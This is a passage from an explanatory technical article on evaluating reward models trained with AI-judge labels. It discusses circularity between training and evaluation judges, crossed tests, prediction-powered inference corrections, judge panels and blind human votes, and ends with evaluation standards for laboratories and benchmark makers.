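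There are at least two possible explanations. With the multilingual reward model, the chatbot was trained on prompts from that model's own dataset, and training on Chinese or Korean prompts may help less on tests that are mostly in English. Or the English reward model may have pushed the chatbot toward longer, more elaborate answers, which the AI judges rewarded. Arena votes could show whether the chatbot really improved or changed mainly in ways that suit AI judges, but the paper relies on automatic benchmarks to evaluate the chatbots.

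People labeled the training data, so the reward model was independent of the AI judge. But all the evidence of improvement came from that judge, so the test can't show whether users would prefer the result.

### High scores on seven benchmarks and near-chance scores on one

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, by contrast, used AI to label preferences on a much larger scale. Its dataset has 40 million pairs, 26 million of which were kept after curation. People checked and labeled part of the data, and AI judges then labeled far more than people could, using those labels as a guide. The eight resulting reward models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. According to the paper, the 8-billion-parameter model ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks tested, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher average score than the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

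Success on seven benchmarks is stronger evidence than success on one, because a quirk in a single test can't explain it. Still, the sharp fall Wang measured after removing an odd instruction from JudgeBench's questions shows at least part of the gain was specific to how that test was written.

A study of scientists provides a more demanding check, because reward-model developers had not been trying to predict these scientists' judgments. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 AI models propose hypotheses based on recent research papers. They then asked those papers' authors to rate the proposals for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. In total, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

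Bao and colleagues paired hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently, and held back 5,000 pairs for testing. They tested the top three reward models from RewardBench and an AI judge that could search the literature. They also trained their own reward models on the scientists' ratings, starting from the language model Qwen3-14B.

| Model | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
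|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on ratings, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research as judge | 43% | 41% | 55% |

The Skywork model was the best of the three from RewardBench. With thousands of pairs, 55% is probably better than guessing, but too low to be useful in practice. The AI judge did even worse on two of the three questions. It tended to give every hypothesis a similar rating, slightly above the middle of the scale, so it often failed to pick a winner.

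General reward models such as Skywork's are at a disadvantage on this test because they give each answer one overall score and weren't trained to rate novelty separately from feasibility. The models trained on the ratings learned from the same kind of judgments they later had to predict, which gave them an advantage. Scientists rated hypotheses as more feasible and more probable when the hypotheses resembled their own ideas, so a reward model that predicts their ratings may partly be predicting that preference.

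The low scores are therefore weak evidence against AI labels in particular. A reward model trained on ordinary human preferences might do just as badly, because people choosing between chatbot answers rarely have to judge an untested hypothesis in biology. But the results show that a reward model can rank first on seven benchmarks and still be almost unable to predict expert opinion in a new field.

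The experts' opinions are noisy. In peer reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, Bao and colleagues found that two reviewers agreed 61% of the time on which of two papers was better. The team's reward models score slightly higher, but on a different task. Predicting which of two ideas a scientist will prefer for extending their own paper may be easier than predicting how a stranger will review a finished paper.

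### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained two otherwise identical reward models on the same response pairs, one with AI labels and one with human labels, and then tested the models and the chatbots trained with them on arena votes.

An experiment with PaLM 2 by Lee and colleagues at Google comes closest to answering this question. For summaries and helpful dialogue, policy models trained with AI labels were about as popular as those trained with human labels. But the experiment used hired raters and a narrow set of tasks, and the reward models trained on human labels scored higher on its accuracy test. The labels also differed in form, since PaLM 2 gave a probability for each answer, such as 60% and 40%, while a human label named only the winner.

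AlpacaFarm made a similar comparison with crowdworkers and found that labels from a single GPT-4 prompt produced a little over half the improvement that human labels did. Together, the two experiments suggest that AI labels can produce improvements that people notice, but their results differ on how large those improvements are relative to those from human labels. Neither paper compares the human verdicts on the two final models with scores from the judge that supplied the labels, which would be needed to measure inflation.

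One likely reason nobody has run the full experiment in an arena is the number of votes it would need. Two chatbots trained on different labels could easily differ by as little as ten points on Arena's scale, which means the higher-rated one would win 51.4% of the time. To detect that difference four times out of five, researchers would need about 9,500 votes on that pair alone, not counting ties. Frick and colleagues collected 12,190 votes for their whole experiment, or about 190 for each pair.

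## How to build an evaluation that does not depend on the training judge

An evaluation is independent of the training judge only if its verdicts come from people or, when answers can be checked automatically, from a program. Human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, so the practical problem is to find where the judge has already influenced a test, measure how much that matters, and learn as much as possible from a few hundred human labels.

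### Recording who supplied each part

A developer should first list who or what wrote the prompts, wrote the answers, labeled the training pairs, labeled the test pairs and judged the comparisons behind the final win rate. For UltraRM, a reader could then see that the win rates depend on GPT-4's verdicts but the accuracy score doesn't.

Each entry needs the exact model version and sometimes the source of that model's own training labels. Skywork's first reward models learned mostly from ArmoRM's labels, so their record should also list whoever labeled ArmoRM's training data. Each entry should also distinguish the model that wrote a wrong answer from whatever judged it wrong. NVIDIA's researchers confused these two roles when they counted LLMBar's GPTInst and GPTOut pairs as GPT-4-labeled.

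The record should also include the base model of each reward model. Malik and colleagues tested reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (a family of open chatbots from the Allen Institute for AI) on answers from eight language models. Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own base model or a close relative slightly higher than the other groups did, regardless of the preference data used in training. A benchmark whose answers all came from one model family could therefore distort a comparison even if people provided every label.

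### RewardBench 2, subset by subset

RewardBench 2 is a good test of such a record because each of its six subsets got its labels in a different way. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions from chatbot users. In most subsets the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The last column of the table comes from *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026), which searched several benchmarks for faulty gold labels. Land also worked on RewardBench 2.

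| Subset | Items | What set the gold label | What people checked | Likely faulty labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o, with a second check by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | a sample | 10% |
| Precise instruction-following | 160 | a program | every item | 21% |
| Math | 183 | the most common answer among several models | every item | 9% |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o, applying written rules | every item (Malik) or about half (Land) | 7% |
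| Focus | 495 | how the team produced the wrong answers | the method, not every item | 10% |
| Ties | 102 | the team, with help from AI models | every item | not audited |

Factuality is the subset most exposed to circularity. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate ones, Claude then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. This removes mistakes that only GPT-4o makes but keeps any that Claude shares. GPT-4o also influenced the Safety labels, though people corrected much of its work there. The final score is an unweighted average of six subsets, so GPT-4o influenced the labels behind a third of the score.

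Malik and colleagues' training runs show a pattern that circularity would produce. They trained reward models from five small chatbots, using either 270,000 preferences labeled by GPT-4o or Skywork's 80,000 pairs. On Factuality, the GPT-4o-labeled data did better with all five chatbots, by 8.5 to 12.9 points. On Math, the two datasets were level on average, and on Focus, Skywork's data did better by about 15 points.

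However, the GPT-4o-labeled data may have led on Factuality because it teaches more about factual accuracy. It trailed by about seven points on Safety, where GPT-4o also did much of the labeling, and the datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels. Even if the whole 11-point average lead on Factuality were circular, it would raise the overall score by less than two points. Nobody can tell from RewardBench 2 alone whether the lead comes from circularity or better training data, because Factuality has no independent human labels.

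### What RewardBench 2 scores predict

The win-rate entry in the record covers who judged the results when developers used the reward models. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from a Tulu chatbot on seven standard tests. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average result on these tests. Answer keys and programs score six of the tests, which cover mathematics, code, reasoning, factual questions and instruction-following, and an AI judge scores the seventh, AlpacaEval.

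The correlation therefore depends little on AI judges, but it can't show whether users would prefer the selected answers, because no people judged them. The test conditions also favored a strong correlation. The 113 reward models ranged from very poor to very good, and the team chose a weak chatbot because a stronger one gave so many correct answers that choosing among them made little difference.

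The scores predicted the results of PPO training much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu chatbot separately with each of 17 reward models and averaged each version's results on nine automatic tests, again without human judges. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Chatbot's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones, built on Tulu | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
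| Three poor ones, built on Tulu | 6.1, 21.9 and 42.0 | 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4 |
| Three built on Llama | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork's data | 65.6 and 66.7 | 58.5 and 57.0 |

A low score was a useful warning, but above about 50, higher scores did not improve the chatbot further. The highest-scoring reward model, built on Llama, barely improved it. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other accuracy benchmarks, and they advise developers to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the model itself. Even a benchmark with fully independent labels can therefore fail to show which reward model is best for a particular training run.

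### The crossed test

The record shows where circularity could arise, and a crossed test measures it. A researcher trains three reward models from the same base model on the same pairs of answers, using labels from judge A for the first, judge B for the second and people for the third. Judge A, judge B and people then each label the same new test pairs, and the researcher scores all three reward models against each set of test labels.

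The four figures for judge A and people in the table come from the worked example of a shared judge. The other figures are invented to complete the table.

| Source of training labels | Accuracy against judge A | Accuracy against judge B | Accuracy against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 88% | 84% | 76% |
| Judge B | 84% | 87% | 77% |
| People | 80% | 80% | 84% |

The circular part of judge A's comparison is a difference of differences:

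(88 − 76) − (80 − 84) = 12 + 4 = 16 points

The first bracket compares two scores for one reward model, so the model's general ability cancels out. But the 12-point gap alone could mislead, because one set of labels may be easier to match. On MT-Bench, even reward models trained on human preferences matched GPT-4 about ten points more often than they matched people. The second bracket measures the same gap for a reward model that was not trained on judge A's labels, and subtracting it leaves the effect of the training labels. The 16 points are the difference between the two models' gaps.

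Judge B's scores show how much of the problem changing judges would solve. If judge A scored the model trained on judge B's labels, the circular part would be (84 − 77) − (80 − 84) = 11 points. In this example, using an unrelated judge removes less than a third of the effect, and the rest comes from preferences that the two judges share.

The three training runs need to match in everything except the labels, because other training choices can move a score by several points. Each run also needs to be repeated several times with different random starting points. If the two models' choices on disputed pairs are unrelated, 400 test pairs would measure the 16-point effect to within about six points. The existing evidence suggests an effect closer to three points, and reliably detecting one that size would take around 1,700 pairs or more.

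The human training labels would be the most expensive part, but a researcher can reuse existing ones. HelpSteer3 contains more than 40,000 human preferences, and AI judges could relabel the same pairs. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports that 100,000 GPT-4 judgments cost about $4,000. At that price, two new sets of labels for 40,000 pairs would cost about $3,200.

Part of the 16 points may still be legitimate if judge A is sometimes right where it disagrees with people. Experts could settle this by examining a random sample of the disputed pairs without knowing which labels came from the judge and which came from people.

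### Correcting AI labels with a random human sample

A laboratory with a large AI-labeled test set can also use a small number of human labels to correct its results. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the judge's verdicts alone aren't enough to determine how much of its preference for, say, elaborate answers is bias, so any correction made without trusted labels rests on an assumption.

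The standard method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, apply it to AI judges. For each test pair, let j be 1 if the reward model's choice matches the judge's label and 0 if it doesn't, and let h be the same for the human label. The laboratory knows j for a large number of pairs, N, and both j and h for a separate random sample of n pairs. The corrected accuracy is

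(average of j over the N pairs) + (average of h − j over the n pairs)

The second term estimates the judge's bias. In the example, the AI-labeled reward model scores 88% on the large set. The laboratory has people label 400 more pairs, chosen at random. In a typical sample, the model agrees with the judge on 352 of these pairs (88%) and with people on 304 (76%). The correction is therefore 76 − 88 = −12 points, and the corrected score is 88 − 12 = 76%.

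The corrected score is right on average however biased the judge is, but it isn't necessarily precise. Here, it has a margin of error of about 4.2 points, about the same as using the 400 human labels alone. The correction is very slightly worse, equivalent to using about 393 human labels.

A refined version, PPI++, gives the AI labels a weight, w:

(average of h over the n pairs) + w × (average of j over the N pairs − average of j over the n pairs)

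This starts from the human result and adjusts it if the judge's labels suggest that the sample was easier or harder than the large set. Setting w to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI labels. The best value is

w = Cov(h, j) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(j))

In the example, the reward model matches both the judge and people on 72% of pairs, so the covariance is 0.72 − 0.76 × 0.88 = 0.0512. The variance of j is 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056, which gives a weight of 0.48 when N is very large. If the 400 pairs were slightly easy, and the reward model scored 90% against the judge and 77% against people on them, the estimate would be 77 + 0.48 × (88 − 90), or about 76%.

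With this weight and unlimited AI labels, n human labels give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between h and j. Here ρ² is 0.136, so 400 human labels give the precision of about 463, and the margin of error falls from 4.2 points to 3.9.

### Why correction saves so few labels

A judge can agree with people on 80% of pairs and still miss most of the reward model's errors. People find the reward model wrong on 24 of every 100 pairs, and the judge marks it as correct on 16 of those. Adding more AI labels doesn't help, because they contain the same mistakes.

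Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge agrees with people no more often than the tested model does, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so even unlimited AI labels can at most double the effective number of human labels. They also prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same random samples of right-or-wrong verdicts.

The condition holds for the human-labeled reward model in the example, which matches people on 84% of pairs while the judge matches them on 80%. It doesn't hold for the AI-labeled model, which matches people on only 76%. When the condition doesn't hold, the limit is two divided by the ratio of the judge's error rate to the model's, here 2 / (20/24) = 2.4. The actual gains are 12% for the human-labeled model and 16% for the AI-labeled one, far below either limit.

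When GPT-4 judged MT-Bench answers, the largest possible gain was close to a doubling for some models but never reached it. On multiple-choice questions, it exceeded a doubling only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Dorner and colleagues add that gains in earlier applications rarely exceeded 50%.

Newer judges haven't clearly changed this for chat. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of human preferences between chatbots. That rate implies a gain of about 16% if the chatbot being evaluated wins half of its comparisons and the judge errs equally in both directions. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, using the judge's confidence instead of its verdict alone consistently helped. The gain can also be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

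Arawjo released evalstats, a free tool that applies these corrections to a spreadsheet of results, in September 2026 (*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*). Arawjo's simulations suggest that AI labels are worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, and that the judge is too poor to use when ρ² is below 0.2. The judge in the example falls below 0.2 even though it agrees with people on 80% of pairs. A laboratory in that position should report the accuracy on its 400 human labels and use the AI labels only to measure the inflation.

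Arawjo also warns against justifying significance tests on raw AI scores by citing high agreement with people. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect. The tool requires at least 15 human labels, but that is far too few for a useful accuracy score. With 15 labels, the 76% would be uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way.

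The correction also depends on accurate human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if annotators make mistakes, the method measures agreement with the annotators rather than correctness. Evaluators can adjust for this using known human error rates if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', which is doubtful when both the judge and the annotators prefer long answers.

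Researchers can reuse human labels on a fixed set of answer pairs to evaluate any number of reward models. They still have to calculate the correction for the judge's bias separately for each model, because the bias may be +12 points for one and −4 for another. They can't reuse the labels this way for policy models, because each new policy model writes new answers that people have to judge.

Bridge, a method from Maia Polo and colleagues, can correct single verdicts as well as averages. It fits a regression that predicts human choices from the judge's probabilities and, optionally, from features such as length. On arena data, it used few human labels to bring six judges' verdicts closer to people's. But its accuracy depends on how well the regression describes the judge's bias, whereas PPI's average is correct even if the judge's errors follow no simple pattern.

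### Other judges and panels of judges

Switching to a judge from another company is the cheapest remedy. It reduces the influence of the training judge's own preferences but does not remove the errors that leading models share. The choice of replacement also affects the result. When Awuni and colleagues changed the mix of model families on a panel of judges, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

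A panel averages out quirks that only one judge has. According to *LLM-FACETS* (2026), an earlier study found that a panel of smaller models outperformed a single leading judge at up to a seventh of the cost. But a panel provides far less information than the same number of independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using questions that were each labeled by 100 people. The nine judges provided as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and as much as 2.0 on RewardBench pairs. The panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap.

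Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated Qwen3 votes. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either when all the judges used the same prompt.

Panels look better when the goal is to predict the range of human opinion. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges together estimated the distribution of people's answers about as well as a random sample of two to four people. Adding more judges would barely improve the estimate. They also improved panels of five or seven by replacing one or two of the strongest judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes. Choosing those replacements required human labels, so a panel can reduce the need for people but still requires some.

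### Sending people the pairs on which judges disagree

If two judges agree on most pairs, it seems sensible to spend human time on the rest. The resulting sample is no longer random, so the laboratory has to reweight it. Suppose that two judges disagree on 20% of a large test set. People label 200 of the disputed pairs and 100 of the others, and the reward model matches them on 50% of the disputed pairs and 90% of the others. The raw accuracy is 190 out of 300, or 63%. The correct estimate gives each group its share of the full test set:

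0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%

Each label from an undisputed pair now counts eight times as much as one from a disputed pair, so a few unusual answers among the 100 undisputed pairs can noticeably move the result. The margin of error is about 4.9 points, compared with 4.3 for a simple random sample of 300. Labeling about 90 disputed pairs and 210 others would reduce it to 3.8. Oversampling disputed pairs therefore reduces the margin of error if done mildly but increases it if done heavily.

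Skipping the pairs on which all the judges agree would be the worst mistake. All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and they were wrong on 29 of those 319. A laboratory that labeled only the disputed pairs would miss such errors, and a reward model trained on any of these judges' labels is likely to copy them.

Ordinary PPI assumes that sampling doesn't depend on previous votes, so it no longer applies if people use earlier results to choose the next pairs to label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for rankings built from pairs chosen this way. A small laboratory can avoid this problem by fixing the sampling rates in advance and recording them.

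### Checkable answers and faulty gold labels

Questions whose answers can be checked need no judge and few people. Frick and colleagues' method for PPE works with any test that has an answer key or a program to check the answers. They discarded most questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's 32 answers were correct, partly to exclude lucky guesses backed by nonsensical reasoning. The model made the remaining mistakes naturally, so they resemble those a reward model scores during training.

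Items scored by an objective check can't test tone or tact, and the check may still favor the worse answer. In Land and Bikel's audit, the RewardBench 2 subset labeled by a program had the highest share of suspect labels, at 21%. An answer can satisfy a constraint such as ending every sentence with an emoji and still be worse than one that violates it.

The audit uses results from 114 models. On a sound item, stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to choose the gold answer. If they are less likely to, the label is probably wrong. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% of those with a clear verdict were mislabeled. One of the mislabeled items, whose gold answer states that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan, was among the 37 MT-Bench items selected for RewardBench using GPT-4's ratings.

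The audit also found a reward model that fits the benchmarks too closely. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, first among the models Malik and colleagues list, agreed with 78% of the suspect gold labels, while other reward models agreed with 38%. It may have been trained on the test data or adapted to the benchmarks in some other way. Land and Bikel can't tell which, because Skywork hasn't released the training data.

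This method treats agreement among strong models as a sign that an answer is correct, and Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to check its results. If GPT-4o mislabeled an item because of a preference that most strong models share, those models would also choose the wrong answer, and the audit would miss the error. The similar rates for Factuality (10%) and Math (9%) are therefore only weak evidence that GPT-4o's labels are as good as human-checked ones.

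### A blind human vote on the trained model

Accuracy tests do not show whether a reward model produces a policy model that people like. To find out, a laboratory has to train a policy model with the reward model and ask people to compare its answers with those of the starting model, in random order and without knowing which is which. Frick and colleagues did this for nine reward models with arena votes, and they call the full process prohibitively expensive for routine testing.

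A smaller version is affordable. With about 200 decisive votes, the test will detect a true win rate of 60% four times out of five. With about 780, it will detect 55% equally often, which is roughly the advantage the best reward model produced in Frick and colleagues' experiment. The AI judge should score the same answers. If the judge gives the trained model a 65% win rate and people give it 55%, the difference is an estimate of how much the judge overstates the gain by human standards.

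Votes still measure taste, so evaluators should correct for voters' preference for length and formatting, for example with style control. The voters should be experts when the answers are technical or medical. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts AI ratings as a substitute in low-stakes settings with well-defined criteria, but treats expert ratings as the standard for areas such as safety and mental health.

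### A minimum for small laboratories and a fuller standard for benchmarks

The following would be a reasonable minimum for a small laboratory that releases an AI-labeled reward model:

- Publish the record of who wrote the prompts and answers, labeled the training and test pairs, and judged the win rate.
- Have people label at least 400 random test pairs. At the 10.4 minutes per careful comparison that Feng and colleagues measured, this would take about 70 hours.
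- Report the accuracy against people and against the judge side by side, with margins of error.
- Add a test with checkable correctness. Running all of RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes for an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and its Math and instruction-following subsets don't rely on an AI judge's preferences.
- Before claiming a better chatbot, collect about 200 blind human comparisons, or another 35 hours of work at the same pace.

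The maker of a benchmark should do more, because hundreds of developers may rely on its labels. It should publish the source of every gold label and store human and AI labels separately, so that anyone can calculate how much a new reward model's score differs between the two. Three human labels on each of 1,700 pairs would be enough to look for a three-point effect in a crossed test, and would take nearly 900 hours at the pace of Feng's researchers. The benchmark maker could also publish the three reward models from that test as reference points.

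The benchmark's maker should also audit the labels before release and again as stronger models appear, with people reviewing a random sample of the items that pass. The maker should keep some test pairs private and regularly replace old prompts with new ones, as Frick and colleagues can do by drawing fresh votes from the arena. The most expensive requirement is a blind vote on policy models trained with several of the reward models that the benchmark ranks. Even 12,190 votes were too few for Frick and colleagues to distinguish most of their closely matched chatbots.
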